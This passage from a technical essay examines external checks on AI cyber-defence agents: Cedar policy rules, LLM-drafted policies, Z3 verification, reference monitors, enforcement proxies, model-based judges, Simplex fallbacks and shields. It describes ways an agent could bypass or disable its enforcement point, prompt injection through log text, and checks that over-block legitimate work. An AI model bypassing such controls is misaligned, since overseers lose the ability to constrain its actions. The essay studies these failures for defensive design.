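Where the possible harm is serious, therefore, something outside the agent has to check its actions. The NCSC reached the same conclusion in interim advice that Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026. The agency wrote, according to Turner, "Do not rely on prompting alone", and told organisations to combine prompts with technical and operational controls. It also said that attackers may bypass a model's built-in safeguards, and listed "deterministic provers" among the possible extra protections.

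The premise about serious harm is the most open to challenge, because it is false for many actions. If an agent collects extra logs against instructions, the damage is usually small, and a prompt may be enough protection. But the argument is strong for isolating servers and suspending accounts.

The best reply is that a policy-aware agent can help in ways that a separate rule checker cannot. Suppose the rules allow the agent to isolate the application server and don't mention migrations. An agent whose prompt tells it to avoid disrupting planned work may find the change request for a migration and ask before isolating the server, while a rule checker would allow the isolation. A policy-aware agent also wastes less time. If the rules forbid isolation, an unaware agent may propose it repeatedly while the ransomware keeps encrypting files, whereas an aware one can go straight to a permitted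 action, such as stopping the process that is renaming the files.

All this is true, but it concerns only how often the agent errs. An agent that makes 200 proposals a day and breaks the policy in one of every 1,000 will still break it about every five days. The reply is a good reason to make the agent policy-aware in addition to checking its proposals.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

A program that applies fixed rules needs the policy in a form that it can evaluate. Suppose the owner has written: "Do not isolate customer-facing servers without approval, except during a confirmed ransomware outbreak." Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, is designed for rules about who may do what to which resource. In Cedar the sentence might become:

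```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Isolate", resource)
when   { resource.customerFacing }
unless { context.approved || context.outbreakConfirmed };
```

The principal is whoever requests the action, here the agent, and the resource is the server. The two vertical bars mean "or". Cedar refuses an action if any "forbid" rule matches it or if no "permit" rule does, so the owner also needs a permit rule that lets the agent isolate servers.

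The rule depends on three true-or-false facts and forbids one of their eight combinations, a customer-facing server with no approval and no confirmed outbreak. A computer can check this almost instantly, but neither the rule nor the agent's proposal contains any of the three facts.

- "Customer-facing" requires an inventory of servers, and somebody must have decided what the label covers. No customer may ever connect to the application server, yet the company's website may stop working without it.
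- "Approval" requires a record of who approved which action on which server, and until when.
- "Confirmed" requires a person or a sensor with the authority to confirm. If the detector that raised the alarm also sets this field, the word adds nothing, and the agent may isolate the application server in the middle of its migration.

Whoever writes the rule must also decide what happens when a fact is missing. If a new server isn't in the inventory yet, treating it as customer-facing is safer for its customers.

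Even with perfect data, the rule differs from the sentence. Its outbreak field describes the whole company, so confirmed ransomware on three laptops in a branch office would lift the protection from every customer-facing server. The rule also covers only one action, so it would not match if an agent instead took the web shop offline by blocking all traffic to it at the firewall. Whoever wrote the sentence would presumably object to both results, but Cedar would report no error for either.

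### Letting language models write the rules

Real policies contain dozens of such sentences, and translating them by hand is slow. Some will never become rules. In *On Automating Security Policies with Contemporary LLMs*, Fernández Saura, Jayaram and colleagues (2025) picked ten published policies for countering attacks on Windows systems but had to drop four because they included steps for people, such as issuing new security badges. Finding the rules in ordinary documents is also hard. When Kholkar and Ahuja asked language models to extract the security requirements from the SOC application's design documents, the best model found 19 per cent of the requirements engineers had identified.

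Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, start from a written policy and use language models to translate it into Cedar. Their company, Sondera, publishes the software that enforces the result. The method is a loop between a generator and two critics:

1. An ordinary program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, a list of the actions and data fields that the rules may mention.
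2. A language model receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy, and writes candidate rules.
3. The "hard critic", a set of fixed checks, looks for syntax errors, fields that are not in the schema, rules that can never apply and rules that contradict each other. It sends any errors back to the generator, up to three times.
4. The "soft critic", another language model, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the policy.
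5. The loop repeats until the rules pass, and a separate engine then enforces them.

Mondl and colleagues tested this on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that handle medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier used GPT-5.2 to draft an 88-rule policy for it and had hand-coded 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues translated this policy and added further rules that a language model copied from Hong and colleagues' code. They then replayed recorded runs of the agent, some with ordinary tasks and some with prompts designed to provoke violations, and counted the runs in which Cedar blocked something.

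Cedar blocked between 30 and 58 per cent of the ordinary runs, depending on the tools the agent had used, and between 72 and 86 per cent of the adversarial ones. It blocked 56 per cent even of the ordinary runs in which Hong and colleagues' safeguards had eliminated every violation of their 23 rules. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their own rules cover more of the policy than those 23 do.

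The results are also consistent with rules that block too much. When the agent tried to write to a medical record, Cedar blocked all 99 adversarial runs and 253 of the 259 ordinary ones. A single rule forbidding every write would have scored slightly better. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and the user to confirm the change. A live agent could respond to this refusal by asking for confirmation and trying again, but the test used recorded runs, so it cannot measure how much useful work would still get done. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage, not usefulness, and warn that developers tend to switch off rules that get in the way.

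Hong and colleagues' safeguards were already in place in 49 of the adversarial runs, and Cedar blocked nothing in seven of them. In five of those seven, the agent refused on its own without calling any tool, and in the other two it only looked up information. The five refusals are a small piece of evidence for policy awareness.

The published rules and their comments show where the translation is wrong or incomplete. Four of the policy's eight sections produced no rules because they cover matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent talks, which a fixed rule cannot check. The instruction to retrieve only what is needed became a ban on requesting more than 50 records at once, a number introduced in the translation. The rule therefore allows an agent that needs one record to fetch 50, and it blocks a doctor's request for 60 records even when the doctor needs them all.

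An early version of another rule contradicted the policy by forbidding the agent from marking any order as urgent, which the policy allows if the user asks for it. The replacement searches the user's messages for expressions such as "hurry" and "right away". This is closer to the policy, but a simple word search could also match "no need to hurry".

Omissions matter more here than in REGARD, which blocks any action that no rule covers. The first Cedar rule permits everything and the rest are exceptions, so if the translation leaves out a prohibition, the engine allows the action. If the engine receives no information about the conversation, the rule on confirming changes blocks the write, but the rule limiting a session to one patient does not apply.

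### Searching for a counterexample

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical search for gaps in the rules before anyone uses them. It relies on Z3, a program that tries either to find values that satisfy all of a set of logical conditions or to prove that none exist.

The search covers every case only if the number of cases is finite. ActGov therefore reduces each proposed action and its circumstances to a record, a fixed list of fields with a few possible values each. Software fills some fields, such as whether an approval is still outstanding. A language model fills those that require understanding text, such as whether a value in a command came from the user or from an untrusted email. It must choose each answer from a set list. The remaining fields combine others with "and", "or" and "not".

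The rules have three layers. One limits the agent to the tools that the user's task requires, another contains prohibitions that hold for every task, and a third sets conditions that the agent must meet first, such as getting approval when the target is uncertain. A language model drafts them from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and records of failures. People also write safety assertions, which are statements that must hold whatever happens. For each assertion *A*, Z3 looks for a record *r* and a decision *v* (allow or deny) that satisfy

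Domain(*r*) ∧ Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*)

In words, *r* is a possible record, the rules produce decision *v* for it, and that decision violates the assertion. If Z3 finds such a pair, the rules have a gap and the language model revises them. If Z3 proves that no such pair exists for any assertion, the rules can go into use after administrators review them. Z3 does not run after that, so it does not slow the agent down.

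For the isolation rule, the assertion might be that the agent never isolates a customer-facing server without approval. Z3 would return a counterexample: during a confirmed outbreak, the rule allows the agent to isolate such a server without approval. The owner wanted this exception, so the assertion is wrong, not the rule. The owner can add the exception to the assertion, which removes the counterexample. However, the assertion then repeats the rule, and the proof shows only that the two match. Both would still let the agent isolate the web shop because of three infected laptops elsewhere.

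Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against prompt injection on two sets of office-style tasks, AgentDojo (629 attack cases) and AgentDyn (560). They used half of each set to develop the rules and the other half to test them. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, with people reviewing them. The results for one of the four models that they tried as the agent, DeepSeek-v4-pro, were as follows:

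| Tested on | Rules | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Developed on AgentDyn | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Developed on AgentDojo | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Developed on AgentDyn | 22.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

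ActGov works well on familiar tasks. The models resisted most AgentDyn attacks even with no defence, when between 3.6 and 11.1 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. ActGov cut the figure to 0.7 per cent or less for every model. Qwen3.6-flash completed as many unattacked AgentDyn tasks with ActGov as without it, while DeepSeek completed about a fifth fewer. ActGov was not always the best choice. On AgentDojo, an earlier system called Progent let DeepSeek complete 81.6 per cent of the unattacked tasks and let only 0.8 per cent of attacks succeed.

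On unfamiliar tasks the rules blocked nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues say this provides absolute safety but sacrifices usefulness, and they acknowledge that a defence that blocks every action would also stop every attack. In their trials without human reviewers, three language models each drafted a set of rules. All three sets kept successful attacks on AgentDyn to 0.7 per cent or less, but the agent completed between 28 and 53 per cent of unattacked tasks, depending on the set. The number of attacks stopped is therefore a very poor measure of the rules' quality.

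A policy that blocked all of a defence agent's actions would be unsafe. In a SOC, an attack succeeds if the rules stop the agent from isolating a server that really has ransomware, but AgentDyn would score this only as an uncompleted task. No test of ActGov or the Cedar translation has required the agent to stop an intruder.

The proof also covers only the records. If the language model classifies a forged approval as genuine, the rules will correctly allow the action that the record describes, and the server will go offline without anyone's consent.

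### Consistent rules and intended rules

Cedar's checks and Z3 can establish that a set of rules is formally consistent, meaning that no rule contradicts another and all the stated assertions hold. They cannot check whether the rules say what the policy's writers meant, because they receive that meaning only as more rules. The soft critic does compare the rules with the original text, but it is a language model and can misread a sentence in the same way as the generator. If the sentence is ambiguous, it may have no correct reading.

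The people who wrote the policy can settle some of this if someone asks them about concrete cases. Few will spot a mistake in a line of Cedar, but most could answer a question such as "Ransomware is confirmed on three laptops in a branch office. May the agent take the web shop offline without asking?" If they say no, the rule needs a narrower exception. An engineer could also use Z3 to list every combination in which the rules permit isolation, and describe each one to the policy writers in plain words.

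For the isolation rule, that is only seven short descriptions, and the work would be worth an hour. But the descriptions would not include the firewall loophole, because the rule covers only isolation. Someone still has to think of the other ways an agent could take a shop offline.

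## The check that every action must pass

Every proposed action must pass through an enforcement point, which permits, changes, holds or rejects it. REGARD and the engine that applies Cedar rules are both examples. Even well-written rules cannot stop the agent from isolating a server if it can do so by a route that avoids the enforcement point.

### Three requirements from 1972

The US Air Force faced this problem when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of them could write programs, and a malicious user might write one that read secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must meet three requirements.

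The check must always run. Anderson argues that any program exempt from it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. A defence agent breaks this requirement if it sends its orders through an enforcement point but also holds the administrator's password for the network management tool, since it can then log in and isolate the server directly. The simplest fix is to give the password only to the enforcement point.

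The check must be tamper-proof. This is difficult with defence agents because they often have administrator rights on the machines they protect. If the software that enforces the check runs on one of those machines, the agent could shut it down, perhaps after mistaking it for malware. That software should therefore run on a machine that the agent cannot change.

It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson's example of a failure is GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check when it did work on a program's behalf. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine, and several testers had already broken in. Anderson did not think that such break-in tests could replace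 examination, because a failed attempt shows only that those testers found nothing.

This last requirement is much easier to meet with a short program that compares an action with a list of twenty permitted ones than with a language model that judges actions. Nobody can read through a language model's billions of parameters and establish what it will do in every case.

The American standards body NIST still uses almost the same words. Its catalogue of security controls, which CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces, describes a reference monitor that is "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". But the catalogue leaves this control out of its baseline set even for high-impact systems, so an organisation can follow the baseline without having such a monitor.

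### Evidence for putting the check outside the agent

The earlier argument for a separate program was that, if the agent checks its own actions, anything that corrupts its reading of the policy also removes the protection. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested how much difference the separation makes. They work for Redpanda, which uses the same design in its own products, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

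Their enforcement point is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The tool passwords stay behind the proxy. The platform attaches the agent's identity to each request, outside the part the agent writes, so that an agent cannot impersonate another with looser rules. A connector then translates the request into an action, a target and a set of data fields, and the proxy permits the action, denies it or holds it until someone outside the agent decides. If the proxy can't establish the agent's identity or load the rules, it rejects the request. It also removes confidential data from the tool's reply before the agent receives it.

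Two sets of rules apply. The owner of the data writes the first, which sets the most that any agent may do. The second belongs to one particular agent and can only take permissions away. What can actually happen is therefore

possible actions = (what the password allows) ∩ (owner's rules) ∩ (agent's rules)

where ∩ means the actions that appear in all the sets. Suppose a password can isolate any computer, the owner's rules exclude servers, and the rules for a phishing agent allow only the laptops in the sales office. The agent can isolate a sales laptop and nothing else. Whoever builds the phishing agent can make its rules as loose as they like without ever reaching a server.

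In the test, agents worked on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track problems and requests. The 3,621 trials covered four language models and several kinds of protection. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change took effect. With six data-handling rules in the prompt, 57.6 per cent of trials failed without the proxy and 0.2 per cent failed with it. The gap shrinks to 41.2 percentage points when each group of related tasks counts equally, which is the fairer comparison.

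The forbidden changes matter most for a defence agent, because they resemble an unauthorised isolation. They took effect in 8.1 per cent of trials with no data-handling rules, in 5.5 per cent with the rules in the prompt, and in none when the proxy was added to the prompted rules. Prompting had a much larger effect on the agents' answers, cutting exact disclosures from 27.5 to 3.7 per cent. The prompted agents apparently still fetched data they should not have, but disclosed less of it. Millstone and colleagues also tried a second model that reviewed the agent's messages, but 58.6 per cent of those trials failed because the reviewer read each message only after the tools had acted.

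With the proxy in place, the share of trials in which the agent did the requested job fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. Some of this drop was intended, because twelve of the tasks asked for something the proxy was supposed to refuse or hold. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to tell how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work.

One fault in the experiment shows how much an enforcement point depends on the systems behind it. In 116 trials the simulated software mishandled a query after the proxy had added its restrictions, and in 65 of them it applied a broader filter than the proxy had approved. Leaving out all 116 barely changes the result. But a real management tool could have the same kind of fault, and might then isolate a server's whole group after the enforcement point had correctly approved an order to isolate only that server.

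Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, gave language models 200 real incidents from a financial company's SOC and asked them to draft response plans. Certain actions, such as isolating a computer, needed approval, and a fixed set of rules removed 466 that were proposed without it. Putting the policy in the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break it considerably more often, while GPT-5.2 broke it slightly less often. No one carried out the plans, so their effect on the company's network is unknown.

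### One action through PocketAgents

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) presents an enforcement point built specifically for defence agents that use language models. Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists what the agent may observe and request, a prompt contains the model's instructions for investigating, and a context file describes the local network, including the services that belong there. A reviewer can find out what a new agent may do by reading its files, because adding an agent doesn't change the program that checks it.

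They tested two agents. One looks for command and control, the connection through which malware receives its attacker's orders. The other looks for exfiltration, the theft of data over the network. The only action either agent may request is blocking a network destination.

One of the runs with GPT-5.2 went as follows:

1. **Trigger.** A detection rule flagged a web server as suspicious.
2. **Selection.** The dispatcher, an ordinary program with fixed rules, chose the command-and-control agent because its manifest matched the alert, and loaded its three files.
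3. **Investigation.** The model searched the telemetry, meaning the records that sensors had collected. It could read one store of records and nothing else, and the manifest capped both the number of searches and the number of results. The model found two kinds of traffic from the server to the same address. Traffic on port 9200 belonged to the monitoring system. On port 8888, a program named "splunkd" was calling out like malware awaiting orders.
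4. **Report.** The model ended with a typed report, a form with named fields that each accept one kind of value. It confirmed an attack and named the address and port 8888 as the target.
5. **Checks.** The dispatcher checked that the report had the right form and that the manifest listed the requested action.
6. **Dispatch.** A separate component blocked the destination, and the system recorded the result.

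If the model had filled in the confirmation field with "false", the dispatcher would have accepted the report and done nothing.

The design's third check requires the target to appear in the telemetry the agent retrieved. This would stop a model from blocking an address it had made up, but the dispatcher did not enforce it. Barbieri and colleagues calculated the check from the recorded searches after the runs and found that every block had hit the attacker's real destination. If a model had invented an address, the system would have blocked it and the error would have come to light later. Enforcing the check takes some extra work because the same computer can appear under a name, an address or a user's session, and the dispatcher has to match them.

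Even the full set of checks would leave a large gap. Suppose the model in this run had picked the wrong traffic and reported port 9200. The report would have passed all three checks, because it would have the right form, blocking is on the list, and port 9200 appears in the telemetry. The dispatcher would then have cut the server off from its monitoring system. The context file can name the monitoring service as harmless, but that file is given to the model and isn't used by any of the checks.

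*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that is stricter about form. The model can only choose an action from a short list, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supply the detail, such as which address or user. A separate program checks the detail and writes the actual command from a template, so text that an attacker has planted in a log can't become part of a command. The planted text can still influence which address the model chooses, though, and a check on form won't stop the model from blocking a legitimate address, such as a bank's, instead of the attacker's.

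### Eighteen trials of PocketAgents

The experiment used a simulation of a small company's network and an attack modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware that hit Colonial Pipeline in 2021. The attacker scanned the network, moved from machine to machine, set up command and control, and stole files. One agent defended the network in each trial.

Barbieri and colleagues attempted 36 trials, covering six models and two agents, with three repetitions of each combination. Half of the trials never reached the agent, because two of the model names no longer existed and a third model rejected one of the settings in the request. They excluded these trials, which is reasonable for comparing agents. But the failures would matter to a company that owns a defence agent, because a provider can retire the model while the company is relying on it, and the agent then does nothing.

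The 18 remaining trials ended like this:

| Agent and model | Attack blocked | Malformed report | Decided not to act | Average time to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 | 0 | 0 | 46.0 s |
| Command and control, GPT-4o mini | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50.0 s |
| Command and control, GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 32.0 s |
| Exfiltration, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 | 1 | 0 | 75.0 s |
| Exfiltration, GPT-4o mini | 0 | 3 | 0 | none |
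| Exfiltration, GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 34.7 s |
| **Total** | **13** | **4** | **1** | **45.2 s** |

In the 13 trials with a block, the attack stopped at the first infected machine and the attacker stole nothing. In the other five, the attack ran to completion, with seven infected machines and four stolen files. The blocks came between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. These times exclude detection, so the full response time would be longer.

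GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, and newer models would probably make few errors of form. But six trials is a small sample, and a model that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all six about 18 per cent of the time.

Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used one kind of attack, with the same scenario each time and one prompt per agent. They included no trials without an attack, so the results don't measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic. They also did not test the same models without the typed report and its checks, so nobody can tell whether the enforcement point improved the outcome.

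The check on the action list never rejected anything in the 18 trials, because no model requested a forbidden action. Only the check on form stopped anything, and it did so four times, always during a real attack that then succeeded. The experiment therefore measured the harm an enforcement point can do, but could not test whether it can prevent unauthorised actions. The evidence that it can comes from Millstone and colleagues' office tasks.

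### A correct decision in the wrong form

In three of the four malformed reports, GPT-4o mini wrote an analysis in ordinary prose instead of filling in the form. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports while it was still investigating but left the report out of its final answer. The dispatcher took no action in any of the four cases.

A security guard who had eight reports of a theft in progress would probably not ignore them because a ninth was missing. Barbieri and colleagues reasonably defend the strict rule by arguing that the model's assessment might have changed, so acting on an earlier report could mean acting on evidence the model had since rejected. But if one of the eight reports named the right destination, the company lost four files and had six more machines infected because of the rule.

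Wrongly refusing an action in cyber defence can let an attack continue. Anderson's reference monitor didn't have this difficulty, because refusing is the safe mistake in access control. If it wrongly refused to let a user open a file, the file stayed secret and the user complained.

The system could return a malformed report to the model with an explanation of the error and ask for another. This wouldn't weaken the protection, because the new report would have to pass the same checks, but it may not help much. Four of the 18 reports (22 per cent) were malformed. If each attempt failed independently, a second would cut that to about 5 per cent. But GPT-4o mini failed in all three of its exfiltration trials, which suggests that some models fail at the same task every time, so asking them again would waste time. It would be better to find these failures before deployment and use another model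 for those tasks, and to alert an analyst at once whenever the dispatcher rejects a report during a suspected attack.

Developers can also force many current models to produce output in a fixed format. That should prevent most malformed reports, but not well-formed reports that name the wrong target.

### CyberLLM's second judge

Fixed checks are good at form and poor at sense, so it is tempting to add a language model that asks whether the action is a sensible one. Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, do this in a system for cars, which finds security flaws in vehicle software and logs and then chooses a response. Before each step of the response, a guard applies four fixed tests:

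- The objective must be one of those that the system may pursue.
- The type of action must suit the objective, according to a table that people can inspect.
- Every piece of information behind the action must come from an authenticated source.
- The action may write only to trusted destinations.

A separate language model then judges whether the action really serves the objective in the circumstances. The guard combines its verdict with the table as follows:

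action suits objective = (table allows it) ∧ (model agrees)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the model can block an action that the fixed tests allow but cannot approve one that they reject. This suits a component that nobody can fully examine, because even if an attacker misleads the model, it can approve only actions that the fixed tests already allow.

The attacker may want a refusal, though. Someone who is encrypting a server benefits greatly if the system fails to isolate it. Petrovic and colleagues argue that the judge remains uncorrupted even when an attack has corrupted the rest of the system, but the judge's prompt includes the context of the action. If that context contains text from the attacker, the attacker can try to persuade the judge to say no. A judge that can only tighten the rules protects against wrong actions but makes the system more likely to fail to act when it should.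 A malformed reply has a similar effect, because when CyberLLM's decision model produces one, the system chooses no response.

CyberLLM has three levels of response (soft, moderate and hard). If the guard refuses a step, the system moves up at least one level and plans again. This makes sense if the first response was too weak to work, but little sense if the guard refused because the information came from an untrusted source, which is no reason for a harsher response. The guard also checks the new plan, so the fixed tests still hold, but a false alarm could lead to a more disruptive action than the system first proposed.

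The published results measure only how well the system finds flaws, so they don't settle any of this. Petrovic and colleagues wrote nine pieces of vehicle software with 47 deliberate flaws. The fixed detection rules found 16 of them (34 per cent), and adding GPT-4o raised this to 33 (about 70 per cent), with no false alarms on two clean files. No experiment tests the guard, so the claim that the system "never commits an unsafe action without approval" rests on its design alone.

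A model-based judge also takes time. Koutidis and colleagues placed one before and one after their main model to catch attacks hidden in log text. The judges raised the share of attacks caught from 25 to 94.5 per cent in a test of 200, and blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a message that passes needs three model calls in a row. They used a single desktop-class machine, and faster hardware would help, but they concluded that this setup was too slow to control actions directly. When they put a smaller, faster model in front, the median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks caught fell to 58 per cent.

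### The renaming server at the enforcement point

Suppose the owner of the application server installs an agent that investigates ransomware, built like those in PocketAgents, and adds isolation to the agent's list of actions. The server starts renaming files and a sensor raises an alert. The agent investigates and submits a report in which it confirms ransomware and asks to isolate the server.

The report has the right form, and isolation is on the list. The target was also bound to appear in the telemetry, because the server's own records triggered the investigation. All three checks therefore pass whether the cause is ransomware or the approved migration, and the server goes offline in both cases, although it should do so only for ransomware.

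The enforcement point needs the calendar of planned changes to tell these cases apart, and it should fetch the calendar itself. If it relied on the agent's report, it could approve the isolation even when the model had overlooked the change request. Millstone and colleagues' proxy can use this kind of outside information and can hold an order until someone decides. During the migration window, it would hold the isolation order and refer it to the application team.

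Now suppose there is no migration, and the ransomware encrypts 50 files a second. At the speeds in the PocketAgents trials, the server would lose between 1,300 and 3,800 files after the agent's first prompt, even if everything worked. A model-based judge that took 14 seconds would add 700 files to that loss. If the report is malformed, the dispatcher rejects it, the server stays connected, and the encryption continues until something else stops it or there are no files left.

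## Predicting consequences and falling back to a safe state

Rejecting a bad action does not stop an attack, and an enforcement point can approve an action that is harmless now but causes an outage a minute later. Runtime assurance systems therefore often predict the consequences of each action and switch to a fallback when the agent's decisions can no longer be trusted. Both ideas were used in aircraft and robots before they were used in computer networks.

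### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The best-known fallback design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It has four parts:

- a main controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified
- a monitor that tracks the state of the system
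- a switching rule that gives control to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which it can recover

Suppose a learned autopilot flies a drone close to the ground, and the simple controller can only climb and level off. The system must switch to the simple controller while the drone is still high enough to pull up before hitting the ground.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives one version of the switching rule as an algorithm:

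1. Predict the state *x*<sub>0</sub> that would follow if the main controller's command took effect.
2. From *x*<sub>0</sub>, simulate the simple controller for *N* steps, which gives the states *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>N</sub>*.
3. Accept the command if *x*<sub>0</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*N*−1</sub> ∈ *C*<sub>A</sub> and *x<sub>N</sub>* ∈ *C*<sub>b</sub>.
4. Otherwise, use the simple controller's command.

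*C*<sub>A</sub> is the set of permitted states. *C*<sub>b</sub> is a smaller set within it where the simple controller can keep the system indefinitely. For the drone, *C*<sub>A</sub> might be every position above the ground, and *C*<sub>b</sub> might be level flight at a safe height. The rule accepts a command only if the simple controller could still bring the system into *C*<sub>b</sub> afterwards without leaving *C*<sub>A</sub>, so safety does not depend on the main controller being right.

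One alternative design is a filter that corrects each command slightly instead of replacing it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that such filters can "chatter", or switch rapidly back and forth, and that they need a lot of computation. It favours Simplex where time and computing power are short. A defence agent whose safeguard chattered might isolate and reconnect a server every few seconds, which would probably be worse than leaving it either isolated or connected.

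### Three premises on a computer network

Simplex works if three premises hold:

1. A trusted fallback exists.
2. Someone knows the region from which the fallback can still keep the system safe.
3. The switch comes in time.

All three are plausible for a drone. On a network, each is doubtful.

The trouble with the fallback is that both doing nothing and shutting down can cause harm. A good fallback for the application server would have to be tolerable whether ransomware or a migration is renaming the files:

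| Fallback | If it is ransomware | If it is the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | More files are lost and the malware may spread | No harm |
| Isolate the server | The malware cannot spread, but the service goes down | The service goes down with its files half moved |
| Pause the process that is renaming files | Encryption stops, unless the malware starts another process | The migration is late |

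Pausing the process looks like the best of these, because its worst outcome in the migration is a delay. But it is far from a verified controller, because malware with administrator rights on the server could resume the process, and some migration software may fail if paused. The best fallback also differs between machines. A server that controls a chemical plant, for example, may have no safe way to stop. An owner will probably need several fallbacks and a rule for choosing between them.

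The recoverable region is even harder to determine. Engineers can calculate how far a drone will fall before it starts to climb, because they have equations for its motion and instruments that measure its height. A network's state includes facts that the attacker is hiding. If an intruder has already stolen an administrator's password and moved to a second machine, isolating the first one no longer contains the attack, but a monitor that cannot detect the theft will still classify the situation as recoverable.

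Timing depends on the same knowledge. Suppose the owner could cope with losing 6,000 files, the ransomware encrypts 50 files a second, the monitor checks every 30 seconds, and the fallback takes 20 seconds to work. The monitor can wait for the next check only if

files lost so far + 50 × (30 + 20) ≤ 6,000

After 60 seconds the server has lost 3,000 files. Adding 2,500 gives 5,500, so the agent may keep control. After 90 seconds the sum is 4,500 + 2,500 = 7,000, which is over the limit, so control passes to the fallback. The fallback takes effect at 110 seconds. By then the server has lost 5,500 files, which is within the limit.

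If the malware doubles its speed just after the check at 60 seconds, the server loses 6,000 files by the next check and 8,000 before the fallback works. The monitor applied its rule correctly, but the rule assumed a top speed that the malware exceeded. A drone's motors and weight limit its top speed, but an attacker can read about the rule and write faster malware.

Simplex is still useful for defence agents, as long as the owner does not expect the kind of guarantee a flight engineer gets from it. The owner can verify a small claim, for example that the fallback reaches the server within 20 seconds even when the agent has crashed, and can set limits with a wide margin.

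### Shields and the safety game

Simplex replaces the agent's choice with one particular alternative, whereas a shield removes only the actions that could lead to a forbidden state later and lets the agent choose among the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the need for a shield with the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet, so a rule that forbids only driving over the edge comes too late.

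The shield comes from a safety game between two players. The defender tries to keep a safety property true for ever, a safety property being a requirement that something bad never happens. The opponent, which may be an attacker or simply the environment, tries to break it. A program finds the dangerous states by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks the requirement.
2. Mark every state in which the opponent moves next and has at least one move into a marked state.
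3. Mark every state in which the defender moves next and all its moves lead into marked states.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there is nothing new to mark.

The unmarked states form the winning region, *W*. From any state in *W*, the defender can keep the requirement whatever the opponent does. The shield is then a table of the actions that stay inside it:

Safe(*s*) = { *a* : taking action *a* in state *s* leads to a state in *W* }

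Developers can place a shield before or after the agent's choice, and Pranger and Könighofer (2026) define both forms in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then replaces it if it is unsafe.

The list works well for a learned agent that chooses from a fixed set of actions, because software can switch off the forbidden ones. A language-model agent that writes its own commands might ignore the list, so the shield must also check each command after the agent writes it. Pranger and Könighofer suggest replacing a forbidden action with a fixed substitute, such as braking or doing nothing, but on a network doing nothing may let the ransomware continue. The shield also has to tell the agent about the replacement. If the agent asked to isolate a server and the shield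 slowed the server's traffic instead, the agent would otherwise plan its next steps as if the server were offline.

Where events are uncertain, Pranger and Könighofer compute each action's risk, which is the probability of eventually reaching a forbidden state even if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold. If none do, their pre-shield permits the least risky ones. This ensures the agent has options during an attack, but it means the threshold is not an absolute limit.

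An owner should keep the shield in place after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents performed better during training. In most experiments, though, they behaved less safely once the shield was removed than agents trained without one, perhaps because an agent that never crashes does not learn to avoid crashing.

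### Two replicas and a maintenance window

Suppose a service runs on two replicas, B and C, and at least one must be online at all times. The agent suspects malware on B. It can isolate B, which takes B offline for two steps and cannot be ended early, or throttle B, which slows its traffic. At the next step, maintenance that cannot be postponed takes C offline for one step.

| Choice now | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
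|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate B | B offline, C online | B offline, C offline: **outage** | Both online |
| Throttle B | B slow, C online | B slow, C offline | Both online |

A rule that looks one step ahead allows the isolation. C is online during step 1, so the service still has a replica and meets the requirement.

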